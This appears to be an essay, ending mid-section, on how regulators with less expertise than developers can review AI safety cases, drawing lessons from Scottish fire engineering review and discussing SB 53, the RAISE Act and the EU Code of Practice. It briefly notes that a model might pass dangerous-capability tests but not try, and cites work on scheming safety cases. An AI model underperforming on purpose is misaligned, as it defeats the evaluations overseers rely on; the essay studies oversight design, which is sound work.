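# Judging AI safety cases without the developer's experts: lessons from the review of fire engineering designs

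## What a safety case is, and why its reader may know less than its author

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The people who build the system normally write it before a big decision, such as whether to start up a plant or release a product. A regulator or other reviewer then decides whether to believe it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts how the method entered British nuclear regulation in 1965. It has since spread to carmaking, healthcare, high-rise buildings and, more recently, AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), have written safety cases into their safety policies, and Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

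The reader of a safety case usually did not build the system, as its author did, and may never have built anything like it. Building authorities, the public bodies that approve building designs, have faced this problem since the 1980s, when British engineers began submitting fire safety designs justified by calculations instead of by compliance with fixed rules.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts, which in plain words are a claim, an argument, evidence and the conditions of use. A developer that wants to release a new model might, for example, have to support the claim that the model will not help anyone make a biological weapon.

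The claim is that the risk is low enough. In their own sketch, Buhl and colleagues define "low enough" as a chance below one in ten million a year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so it could not do serious harm even if it tried. The evidence is a set of tests of that ability, which the model failed. The conditions cover who can reach the model, by what route and with what monitoring, and how long the case remains valid. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of better prompting and tools plus some further training, and must write a new safety case once the model improves by more than that.

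This is an inability argument, and it is about the simplest safety case anyone could write for an AI system. The hard part, which is easy to miss, is explaining why failing these particular tests means that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. The tests may have been harder than the real task, in which case failing them proves little. The testers may have given the model worse tools than a customer will, or the model could have passed but did not try. The developer has to rule these out, since a reviewer should presume the system unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. But a reader who does not know how people test models can understand every sentence of the document and still be unable to tell whether the evidence supports the claim.

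Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, think that most AI safety cases are too thin. Developers write them after the model exists and base them on tests of the finished product. The case for certifying an aircraft, by contrast, rests mostly on the careful decisions engineers made throughout its design, and only a little on the absence of crashes during testing. If they are right (and the comparison seems fair), a proper AI safety case would also have to cover choices about training data and methods, which an outside reader is even less able to judge than a test score.

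Nobody has shown that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues, who favour them, concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review.

### From fixed rules to arguments in building control

For most of their history, building authorities checked drawings against prescriptive rules rather than assessing arguments. Such rules fix the solution in advance, for example by setting the maximum distance to a stair or the minimum time a wall must last in a test furnace. Spinardi, Bisby and Torero (2016), in *A Review of Sociological Issues in Fire Safety Regulation*, trace this approach back to the Great Fire of London in 1666, after which Charles II ordered people to build only in brick or stone. Rules accumulated after later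 fires, and by the end of the 1970s the building regulations for England and Wales ran to 307 pages.

Some of the numbers have peculiar origins. British practice long assumed that people should be able to get out of a fire within two and a half minutes. This is said to be the time it took to play the national anthem during a fire at Edinburgh's Empire Palace Theatre in 1911. According to Built Environment Journal, ten performers died in that fire, but all 3,000 people in the auditorium got out in about two and a half minutes, and the Home Office used their exit as an example in a 1934 safety manual for theatres. One calm evacuation is weak evidence for a general rule. Law and Beever (1994), in *Magic Numbers And Golden Rules*, complained that regulators accept figures like this without question but demand a disproportionate standard of proof from any engineer who proposes something else.

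The rules may be crude, but they seem to have served people well, and Spinardi and colleagues say they contributed to the long decline in fire deaths. Still, a building can obey a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. Meacham's *Concepts of a Performance-based Building Regulatory System for the United States* gives the example of the maximum permitted walking distance to an exit. A checker can confirm the distance and still not know how far smoke will have spread by the time the last person leaves. The rules also don't help when an architect designs a building that their drafters never imagined.

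In 1985, the government scrapped the old rulebook for England and Wales and replaced it with a few short statements of purpose, as Margaret Law, a fire engineer at the consultancy Arup, recalled in *Engineering Fire Safety* (2002). Designers could keep using the old numbers as guidance, and many did, or they could show by calculation and argument that a building met the safety goal some other way. The second approach is called performance-based design. It has always been used for a minority of buildings. The American specialists whom Meacham brought together in 1996 expected it to cover 5 to 15 percent.

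Stansted airport, north-east of London, is the standard early example. Norman Foster's practice designed a terminal with a single passenger hall of about 32,000 square metres, 13 metres high and largely without dividing walls. The rules limited how big a space could be without fire-resisting walls, and Law notes that terminals on this scale needed a special relaxation. Arup's case for the hall rested on its height. Smoke rises and collects under a high ceiling, filling the space from the top down while people walk out through the clear air below.

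Waters (1989) reports in *Stansted Terminal Building and Early Atrium Studies* that everyone would be out of the terminal in about four and a half minutes, and that ten minutes after a fire was detected there would still be at least 6 to 7 metres of clear air above the floor. By this argument, passengers had more than twice as long as they needed. But four and a half minutes is roughly twice the escape time in the UK regulations, so a checker who compared the design only with that time would have rejected it. The terminal opened in March 1991 (Historic England, *An interior view of the new terminal building at Stansted Airport*).

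The building authority needed some way to judge whether the 6 metres was right. The figures that Waters reports came from a computer model that divides the hall into thousands of small cells and solves the equations of air flow in each one. Spinardi (2016), in *Fire safety regulation*, instead presents Stansted as a case of straightforward hand calculation, and the basic idea is simple enough to work out that way. Arup had its own program for the modelling but used one from Britain's Fire Research Station, because it thought the regulators would find those results easier to evaluate. So even in one of the first such designs, the author chose its evidence to suit what the reader could check.

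The inputs needed judgement too. Arup assumed that passengers would pause for 30 seconds after detection before setting off. When it timed passengers at another airport's baggage reclaim, the median time to gather their things was 39 seconds, and for groups it was 47. With a safety margin of more than five minutes, the difference hardly matters. But a reviewer has to notice it and explain why it hardly matters, and practice with the old rulebook doesn't teach that.

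### Three kinds of regulation

Not every regulator needs this sort of knowledge. Spinardi, who studies technology and its regulation at the University of Edinburgh, sorts regulation into three kinds by what the regulator looks at.

A regulator can measure outcomes. If a paper mill discharges waste into a river, an inspector can sample the water and fine the mill when pollution is too high, without knowing how the mill operates. But some harm happens before anyone acts, which is tolerable for moderately dirty water and much less so for building fires or plane crashes.

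A regulator can enforce prescribed techniques, as building authorities did with their rules on stairs and walls. This takes skill, because long rulebooks contain many clauses that conflict or fit together badly, and somebody has to decide what they mean. The skill is mostly legal, though, and the checker does not have to know why a rule sets the number it does. In his slides for *Sociological Issues in Fire Safety Regulation* (2014), Spinardi calls this following the letter of the law.

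A regulator can also judge future performance, by deciding whether something nobody has used yet will be safe enough. US aviation regulators want each safety-critical system on an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of flight. That is about 114,000 years, too long to test by flying one aircraft. Since the regulator can't take a measurement or compare the design with a clause in a code, it has to weigh the manufacturer's reasoning, which requires understanding the technology. Performance-based fire designs and safety cases all require this kind of judgment.

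An AI regulator that measured outcomes would have to wait for the catastrophe it exists to prevent. Its remaining options are to prescribe techniques or to judge future performance, and Buhl and colleagues compare the two at length. They doubt that anyone can write good fixed rules for frontier models, which change quickly and which nobody understands in mechanical detail. They also favour safety cases because developers know more than regulators do, so it makes sense for developers to choose the safety measures.

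That is a good reason to let the developer write the argument, but it is also why the regulator will struggle to check it. Buhl and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty. They warn that inadequate safety cases may sometimes pass review, and that a regulator which no longer has to work out good practice for its own rules may learn less about the subject.

### Expertise asymmetry

Spinardi calls this problem expertise asymmetry, meaning that the regulator knows less about a technology than the people it regulates. He thinks it is nearly inevitable, because the people who work on a technology every day understand it best, and governments are unwilling to give a public body the budget it would need to match them. Success in reducing deaths makes the problem worse. Yearly fire deaths in England fell from over 700 in the early 1980s to 275 in 2013–14, which makes it very hard to argue for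 more money for fire regulators. In *Performance Based Design, Expertise Asymmetry, and Professionalism* (2019), he concludes that most regulators lack the knowledge to question what fire engineers tell them.

A reader who knows too little can block a sound design or let an unsafe one through. Spinardi and colleagues describe approvers who insist on the old prescriptive rules because they are comfortable with them, and who therefore block sound designs. So neither a high nor a low refusal rate is evidence of competent review.

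The reader may not notice how much less they know than the author. Waters found that Arup's animated colour pictures of smoke and passengers moving through the terminal helped designers and checkers understand each other. But Spinardi, writing a quarter of a century later, worries that polished graphics leave some regulators unaware of how little they have understood, because the assumptions that determine the result are hidden in the model, even from many engineers.

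Missing knowledge is also a different problem from missing information. A reviewer needs both the whole file and the expertise to understand it, so any remedy has to deal with both problems, as well as with the reviewer's motives. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong.

1. Does the reviewer know enough? This includes knowing when to call in someone else. Regulators can and often do send a fire design out for review, but they still have to understand the answer when it comes back.

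2. Who picks and pays the reviewer? The specialists who advise drug regulators are rarely independent of the drug industry, Spinardi points out, because they learned what they know by working in the same field and most likely have industry money behind their research.

3. What may the reviewer see? A drug company can keep quiet about a trial that went badly, and a manufacturer can do the same with a furnace test. In AI, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, could not establish from the published document whether "internal deployment" of the model meant use by a few teams or by the whole of Google.

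4. What follows if the reviewer objects, or is wrong? If the developer can carry on regardless, an objection is only advice. As for mistakes, a bad fire design can sit unnoticed for the whole life of a building, simply because no serious fire happens to start there. A reviewer who waved it through may never find out, and unless somebody makes mistakes costly, has little reason to look harder next time.

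## How a building authority reviews a fire engineering design

Scotland is a useful example because its government has paid for three studies of these reviews. Anyone who wants to put up or convert a building there needs a building warrant from the local council. According to *Verification*, a page from LABSS, the body that represents the councils' building standards departments, 32 councils check applicants' plans against the regulations. If the plans follow the government's guidance, the Technical Handbooks, a council officer compares the drawings with the rules.

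Suppose a developer wants to turn a Victorian market hall into an exhibition space for 1,500 people. Conservation rules forbid new doorways, so people at the far end would have to walk much further to an exit than the guidance allows. The developer hires a fire engineer to argue that the hall is safe anyway.

### From the brief to the decision

The engineer first agrees a brief with the council. This short document sets out what the engineer has to show, which methods to use, and what result will count as a pass. In a 2018 letter to council chief executives, *The Building (Scotland) Act 2003*, the Scottish Government reminded councils to hold these discussions early and to include the fire service.

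The standard a design must meet is hard to agree on because building laws tend to require "adequate" or "satisfactory" safety without putting a number on either word, as Spinardi and colleagues point out. They cite a similar complaint about America's Life Safety Code, which lists the factors a designer should consider but leaves the designer to propose the figures and the authority to approve them. A council officer may therefore have to negotiate how much smoke people can safely walk through before the calculations begin.

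A building authority can ask whether the new design is at least as safe as a building that follows the old rules. Even engineers with innovative designs usually make this comparison, according to *Time to set new fire safety benchmarks* (2019), an article by a director of the consultancy HKA. Lange, Torero and colleagues object to the same practice in Australia in *Fire Safety Engineering The Methods Report*. Nobody has ever shown that the standard solutions give adequate safety in buildings outside the class they were written for, such as the one the council is reviewing.

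Next the engineer picks the fire scenarios, which specify where the fire starts, what feeds it, which doors are open and whether the smoke vents work. Nobody can calculate every possible fire, so the engineer calculates a few severe ones and argues that the rest would be milder. A fire beside one of the hall's four exits is an obvious choice because it blocks that exit. A fire in the packing crates behind the stands is easier to forget, and if the engineer leaves it out, the reviewer has to notice the omission without any help from the report.

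For each scenario, the engineer then assumes a design fire, which is a curve of heat output over time. The American fire engineer Brian Meacham, who wrote all three Scottish studies, worries that engineers may choose this fire out of habit. In *Feasibility of a Centralized Hub for Verification of Complex Fire Engineered Solutions*, Meacham (2018) asks who inside a firm would challenge a 3-megawatt fire if the firm routinely used one. Colleagues who all learned the same approach will probably find the figure normal.

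Once the design fire is settled, the engineer calculates how long the hall stays fit to walk through and how long people need to leave it, and puts the results in a report. The report is in effect a safety case. Its claim is that everyone gets out in time, its evidence is the calculations, and its conditions of use might include a limit on how much combustible material exhibitors may bring in. Keeping to that limit depends on managers who have not been hired yet. According to Meacham, one common weakness of fire designs is that engineers consider the building in its ideal state and give too little thought to how people will run it.

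The council then decides whether to approve the design, refuse it, ask for more work or hire an outside reviewer. The fire service has a right to comment, and the council must take its comments into account, but the decision is the council's. An officer who cannot judge the calculation can still consider whether to trust the person who sent it. Spinardi and colleagues describe regulators who approve novel designs more easily when they already trust the engineer. Engineering firms sometimes employ former fire officers partly for their contacts.

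### Available and required escape time

Most of the argument in such a report comes down to comparing two times. The available safe escape time runs from the start of the fire until conditions on the way out become untenable, meaning too hot, too smoky or too toxic for people to get through. The required safe escape time runs from the start of the fire until the last person is out. The first must exceed the second by a margin, which the brief should fix. (Engineers usually write "egress" for "escape" and shorten the two to ASET and RSET.)

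The required time has three parts. In the market hall, the detectors might pick up the fire after 90 seconds. The engineer then allows two minutes for people to hear the alarm, look round to see what others are doing and collect their coats. Finally, people queue to get out. The four exits are six metres wide in total, and a common working figure is about 1.3 people a second for each metre of width, so 1,500 people need about 190 seconds. The total is about 400 seconds.

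Each of those numbers is open to question. If the fire starts next to one of the exits and blocks 1.5 metres of doorway, the queue takes about a minute longer. The two minutes allowed for coats and hesitation are a guess about how strangers will behave. City of Edinburgh Council, one of the 32 reviewers, gave another example in a response to a government consultation in March 2026. Engineers often calculate how close people can pass to a kitchen fire before the radiated heat becomes dangerous, but even a correct calculation can leave out whether anyone would be willing to walk towards the flames.

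The available time depends on how fast the fire grows. Engineers usually assume that its heat output rises with the square of time:

Q = αt²

Q is the heat output in kilowatts, t is the time in seconds since the fire took hold, and α is a constant for how quickly the burning material spreads fire. By convention α takes one of four values, labelled slow, medium, fast and ultra-fast, each about four times the one before.

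Suppose conditions in the hall become untenable when the fire reaches 5 megawatts, or 5,000 kilowatts. Rearranging the formula gives an available time of √(5,000/α), so a fire with four times the α reaches that size in half the time.

| Growth rate | α (kW/s²) | Available time (s) | Margin over 400 s | Fire size at 400 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.0029 | 1,313 | +913 | 0.5 MW |
| Medium | 0.0117 | 654 | +254 | 1.9 MW |
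| Fast | 0.0469 | 327 | −73 | 7.5 MW |
| Ultra-fast | 0.1876 | 163 | −237 | 30 MW |

With a medium fire, the hall passes because the last visitor leaves more than four minutes before conditions become untenable, but with a fast fire, people are still queuing to leave by then. The fast fire would also set off the alarm sooner, by 46 seconds if the detectors respond at 100 kilowatts, but the hall would still fail by about 27 seconds.

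A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will find no error in either version, because both use the right formula and take the square root correctly. Whether the design is acceptable depends on whether a fire in the exhibition hall would grow at a "medium" or a "fast" rate, and that depends on what people exhibit there. Bronze sculpture would hardly burn, but a furniture fair would fill the same room with polyurethane foam. To catch the problem, the reviewer needs to know how different goods burn and to ask what events the hall will hold in five years' time.

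A 50 percent safety margin on time would not cover a one-step mistake about the contents of the room here. If the council requires the available time to be at least one and a half times the required time, which here means 600 seconds, the medium design still passes. But the largest α that passes is now 5,000 divided by 600 squared, or 0.0139. That is only 19 percent above the medium value, while the next category up is 300 percent above it.

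The 5-megawatt figure is also an assumption. It is only a proxy for the heat and smoke that drive people out, and how soon heat and smoke do that depends on the height of the ceiling and the size of the vents. If the right figure were 3 megawatts, the medium fire would leave 506 seconds instead of 654, and the hall would miss the 600-second target.

### Assumptions inside a computer model

For a real hall, the engineer would probably use a computer program to work out where the smoke goes. Simpler programs treat the room as two layers, with hot smoke above clear air, while more elaborate ones divide it into thousands of cells.

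In most smoke studies, the engineer still has to choose α, because the program takes the fire's heat output as an input and calculates only what that fire does to the air in the building. If the engineer chooses a medium fire for a furniture fair, even a careful simulation will model the wrong fire. The choice of α, which decided the worked example, is one line in an input file, next to lines for the cell size, the soot that the fuel gives off and the open doors. A reviewer who receives only a report and some pictures of smoke may never see that file.

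Spinardi describes claims that rest on such models as "black-boxed", and asks in his slides on the subject whether regulators are able to criticize "spurious precision". For example, a program could report that the market hall becomes untenable after 653.7 seconds. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on a choice among four categories, and choosing the next one would have halved it.

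Reviewers can use a procedure that the Society of Fire Protection Engineers published in 2011 for deciding whether a fire model suits a particular job. Meacham recommends it to the Scots. The engineer first defines the problem, then selects a candidate model. The third step is to show that the program solves its equations correctly and that its answers match real fires of a similar kind. This is harder for unusual buildings, because agreement with test fires in ordinary rooms is weak evidence about a hall 15 metres high. The fourth step deals with the user, since two engineers can set up the same building in the same program and get different answers. The fifth is to write all of this down.

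Only a reviewer who could have carried out the procedure can check that the engineer followed it properly. Meacham found that Scottish designs varied widely in quality and documentation, and saw "numerous indications" that engineers did not follow the published guides in full. When the documentation is poor, even an expert reviewer has to guess which tools were appropriate and under what conditions.

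### What Meacham found in Scotland

Meacham's first study came out in November 2016. LABSS's *Verification of Fire Engineered Design Proposals* reports that Meacham established a baseline of current practice, identified what each group involved could do better, held a workshop on the findings and wrote them up. The second study, Meacham's *Competency criteria for local authority verifiers when checking fire engineered solutions*, followed in May 2017 and covered the qualifications of the people who check designs. Meacham's comparisons with other countries drew on interviews in New Zealand in 2016 and an international survey in early 2017.

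Some aspects of the Scottish system worked well, but fire engineering competence varied widely among both council reviewers and the engineers who submitted designs. HKA quotes the statement that "resources are lacking for the comprehensive review of 'significant' designs". Few fire engineers were available to councils that wanted an independent review. Meacham concluded that a shortage of qualified fire engineers, across all the main groups, held the whole system back. Some councils had been using the fire service as an outside reviewer, although the law gives the service only the right to comment.

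The 2017 study proposed matching the reviewer's qualifications to the design, at three levels. Checking a design that follows the handbook requires no fire engineering qualification. A limited departure from the handbook requires an incorporated engineer, the middle rank of British engineering registration, and a complex design requires a chartered engineer, the senior rank. Meacham explains that the designer of a complex scheme may use any tool or method, so the reviewer must be able to tell whether the designer used it properly. The reviewer therefore needs about the same training as the designer.

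Meacham suggested triggers for the top level as starting points for discussion. They include any building over 25 metres high or with more than 1,000 people in it, any escape distance that exceeds the guidance by more than about 10 percent, and any comparison of available and required escape time that uses a computer model. The market hall would meet at least two of these, and all three once the engineer uses a computer smoke model.

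The Scottish Government passed the scheme on to councils in May 2017, and several complained that it left them too little flexibility. The government gave them more in a letter of July 2018, writing that a reviewer's knowledge and experience mattered no less than qualifications and that the manager of each council's building standards department was best placed to decide who could check which designs. It also conceded that some councils might, at least for a while, have nobody competent to review designs that departed from the handbook. Experience is surely relevant, but this arrangement relies on a department to judge whether it has the necessary expertise, even when it may not.

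Council officers also have little chance to learn on the job. A review panel on Scottish fire standards estimated, in a report published by the Scottish Government, that probably fewer than 20 designs a year take the full performance-based approach. If these were spread evenly over Scotland's 32 councils, each council would see one every year and a half or longer. But big and unusual buildings tend to go up in cities, so a rural officer could easily go a decade without seeing one. The panel therefore saw merit in a single national hub to check them all. When Meacham asked people in the trade about a hub in 2018, many thought it would be much less necessary if the councils had adequate resources.

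Most of this evidence is testimony. People who write, check and commission fire designs told Meacham how well the system worked, and they may have judged it too favourably or too harshly. Some later support comes from a developers' trade body, the Scottish Property Federation, which complained in a 2026 consultation response of "multiple instances" in which two councils looked at identical circumstances and reached opposite conclusions about compliance. Developers have an interest in easier approvals, but if the circumstances really were identical, one council in each pair was wrong.

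### Why bad fire designs rarely come to light

With most kinds of building defect, mistakes in approval eventually show up, and reviewers can learn from them. A badly insulated office is cold in its first winter, and the tenants complain. Spinardi quotes two engineers, Bullock and Monaghan, who say that structure, sound and warmth concern what a building does every day, whereas fire is an accident that may never happen.

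Fatal fires are especially rare in offices, shops, airports and the other buildings where fire engineers do much of their work. According to figures that Spinardi and colleagues collected, 322 people died in fires in the United Kingdom in 2013–14. Of these, 80 percent died in dwellings and only 17 people died in other buildings. With so few deaths, anyone trying to find out which of last year's approvals were mistakes has almost nothing to study.

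Some invented but not absurd numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a country approves 20 complex designs a year for ten years, half of the resulting 200 buildings are unsafe, and one building in a thousand has a serious fire each year. One of the 100 unsafe buildings would then have a serious fire about once in ten years. That fire could easily happen at night, when the building is empty and escape time doesn't matter. The councils could therefore be approving designs at random and still have a clean record.

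In the Fire Science Show's *Regulatory regimes with Vincent Brannigan* (2024), Brannigan, a lawyer who taught in the University of Maryland's fire engineering department, says that "we can build 100 buildings before one burns down," so experience with any new kind of building is limited. He compares this with the nuclear industry's habit of adding up reactor-years. Fifteen hundred reactor-years may be only about 30 years of experience repeated at many reactors, from which we can't learn what happens to a reactor in its hundredth year. Likewise, a thousand uneventful building-years do not test a fire design, because nearly all of them pass without a fire.

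Engineers learn less than they could even from the fires that do occur. A small fire that the sprinklers put out in a minute does not test the engineer's α, but the owner may well conclude that the design worked. After big earthquakes, a funded team of structural engineers travels to the site to see which buildings stood up. Spinardi wrote in 2016 that fire engineering had no such team, and that proposals to create one had come to nothing. A country with a good safety record also gets less feedback on its new designs than a country with a bad one, because it has fewer serious fires.

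The remaining way to find errors is for someone competent to recheck designs on paper after approval, as auditors once did with 25 submissions to New Zealand's fire service. Otherwise, reviewers have to judge correctly the first time, without practice or feedback.

### New Zealand's verification method

If reviewers cannot judge the engineer's assumptions, the government can set most of them itself. New Zealand does this with C/VM2, its verification method for fire. The designer still calculates how fire and smoke will behave in the particular building, but the method sets the inputs to the calculation and the criteria the results must meet.

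James Firestone, an engineer who reviewed designs for the New Zealand Fire Service, describes the method in John Bishop's *The sharp edge*. A design has to cope with ten set fire scenarios. The building code sets numerical limits on the results, such as how much heat people may be exposed to on their way out and how low smoke may hang above them. Firestone says the method had largely replaced the older route, in which the designer argued from first principles that a building was as safe as one that followed the standard solutions. Meacham adds that the method specifies all input values, including those for computer models.

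Under a method like this, the market hall's engineer could not choose between a medium and a fast fire growth rate. The document would give the rate for an exhibition hall, and an officer who knew nothing about burning foam could look it up and send back a report that used the wrong one. If the prescribed rate were fast, the design would fail, and the developer would have to add sprinklers or admit fewer people. Two councils with the same drawings ought to reach the same answer. Meacham thinks that an incorporated engineer could check such a design, but that an open-ended one needs a chartered engineer.

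This turns the reviewer's work back into something close to checking rules. The host of the Fire Science Show suggested to Brannigan that once a government defines both the test and the passing result, it has written a prescriptive regulation with some extra steps, and Brannigan agreed. Somebody still has to decide how fast to assume a fire grows in an exhibition hall, but a national committee can decide it once, with good advice and time to think, instead of leaving it to an officer who has a deadline and house extensions waiting for review. That seems a sensible way for a country with few fire engineers to use them.

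Lange and colleagues argue that the scenarios that matter depend on the design, so a list drawn up beforehand can leave out the fire most likely to kill people in a building that the committee did not have in mind. They were writing about Australia, which adopted its own verification method in 2019. The list there is officially a minimum, but they expect designers to consider only the scenarios on it, so that the minimum becomes the accepted standard and nobody has to consider new risks.

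Some architects now leave a building's structural wood bare, and Meacham puts any building with an exposed frame of cross-laminated timber in the top level of difficulty. A method that calculated fires only from the contents of a room would count the chairs in a hall but leave out the walls and ceiling, even where they could burn as well. The officer would still find every input correct. Prescriptive rules had the same weakness, which performance-based design was supposed to correct, and a thorough calculation makes it harder to see.

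Meacham reports that opinion on such methods in both New Zealand and Australia ranges from strongly for to strongly against. For Scotland, Meacham suggests using one for simpler designs and keeping open-ended analysis, with properly qualified reviewers, for complex ones. This division seems reasonable in principle, but someone at the council has to recognize from the first drawings when a hall that fits the standard method on paper is too unusual for it.

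## What AI regulators receive from developers and what they can check

In Scotland, nobody may start building without a warrant, so a council that isn't convinced by a fire report can stop the project. Frontier developers need no such permission to release a model. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice require them to disclose what they did about safety, but let them decide whether it was enough.

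### Documents under the three regimes

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires each of them to publish and follow a framework, which is a standing policy on how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what protections it applies and how it keeps the model from being stolen. With every new model, the company must also publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable chance that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

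Normally every three months, the company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The law requires officials to review the reports that companies send after a serious safety incident, but it does not require them to review these summaries.

A company could probably comply with all of this without ever explaining how a particular model's test results support the conclusion that the model is safe. It may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if disclosed. It must describe the kind of material it redacted and keep the full text for five years, but the office has no express right to read that text.

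Staff of the California State Assembly described the state's frontier AI bill as "very light-touch". An earlier version would have required third-party audits for some systems, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. They concede that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, which this verification depends on.

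New York's RAISE Act was stronger when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, that version banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly third-party audit. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and replaced much of the rest with California's wording. The ban would have let the state go to court over a bad safety case, though it would not have required anyone to approve a model in advance. Under the amended law, the state can sue a developer for failing to publish a document, making a misleading statement or breaking its own framework.

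The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but no information about safety. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives it, along with quarterly risk summaries and any incident reports. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026), and opened registration that November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It has broad power to write further rules, so New York could ask developers for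 more later.

Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, objects that developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors, so a careful evaluator and a box-ticking consultant satisfy the law equally well. Schwab also points out that punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks rewards the ones that promise little. Both objections apply to California too. (Illinois has since added a duty to undergo outside audits.)

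The European document comes much closer to a safety case. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, and developers can show that they have met these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way.

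The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits each signatory to writing a framework and then a Model Report for each model. The report must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, all the relevant test results with an account of how the testers got them, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. These are the parts of a safety case, although the Code doesn't use the term. The justification supplies the claim and the argument, and the test results are the evidence.

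The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, gets the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. But the report may arrive too late to matter, because the developer owes it by the day of release and can take 15 more business days if the office has an interim version and considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The public could then be using a model for three weeks before any official sees the test results.

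| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Published July 2025, voluntary |
| For the public | Framework, plus a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments | Same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| For officials | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; statement of ownership | Full framework and Model Report; incident reports |
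| Outside testing | Developer describes any it used | Same | Required, with two exceptions |
| Approval before release | None | None | None |

The Code commits signatories not to release a model unless its risks are acceptable, but each signatory sets the criteria, applies them and makes the decision. The term "confirmed", which the Code uses for a finished framework or report, means only that the company's own managers have approved it. The Commission's power to demand information or order a recall, which began in August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), does not add an approval step.

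### The EU rule on outside evaluators

Unlike either American law, the Code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders test the model before release, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and experience in testing models. The developer must give them enough access, information and time. The Code's example of a suitable period for most tests is 20 business days. The developer may not store or analyse what the evaluators type into the model without their permission.

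A signatory can skip the outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on a set of quick tests, apart from minor gains that add no real risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any difference that would materially raise the risk. This resembles the fire engineer's argument that a design is at least as safe as one that follows the old rules. Both arguments have the same weakness, because somebody must first have shown that the reference is safe. A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 and the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A newer model can serve once its developer has assessed it fully and the AI Office has received its report,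 whether or not the office has read the report or agreed with it.

The damage is limited, because a developer's most capable model yet will normally score higher than the reference model on the quick tests, so it won't qualify for the exception. The exception mostly covers smaller and cheaper models, for which it is reasonable not to repeat work.

The second exception matters more for the most powerful models. It applies when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. An early public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and must explain in its report how it met the condition. The European think tank interface had argued for much the same rule, with outside assessment as the default and an exemption only after a four-week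 search. It reasoned that few evaluators existed yet and that new ones would enter the market if they could count on demand. That seems right, but the developer also decides whether an applicant is good enough, so the AI Office needs to know the field well enough to judge whether qualified evaluators were unavailable or the developer was too selective.

### Checking an inability argument

Suppose a developer sends the AI Office a complete Model Report arguing that its new model cannot help a biology graduate make a dangerous virus. The official who reads it has a science degree but has never tested an AI model.

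The developer begins with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how the AI would help them. Here the developer imagines one person with a modest budget who uses the AI to plan the work and fix mistakes. The official can check from the document whether the developer has considered every risk on the Code's fixed list, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The official can also check whether the imagined user has the same access as a real customer.

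But the official can't tell from the document whether the developer left out the most likely route to harm. The developer may have assessed the risk from a lone graduate when the real danger is a trained team that would save a year of work. Only a specialist in biological weapons could judge that, and some of what such specialists know is probably classified. The official is in the same position as the council officer who had to notice, without help, that nobody had considered a fire in the packing crates.

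Next, the developer chooses its tests. Suppose it used 200 questions about why an experiment failed, plus a trial in which volunteers planned a harmless laboratory procedure with or without the model. An official can draw a grid with the stages of the imagined attack down the side and the tests across the top. If no test covers a stage, the official will see an empty row, even without any expertise.

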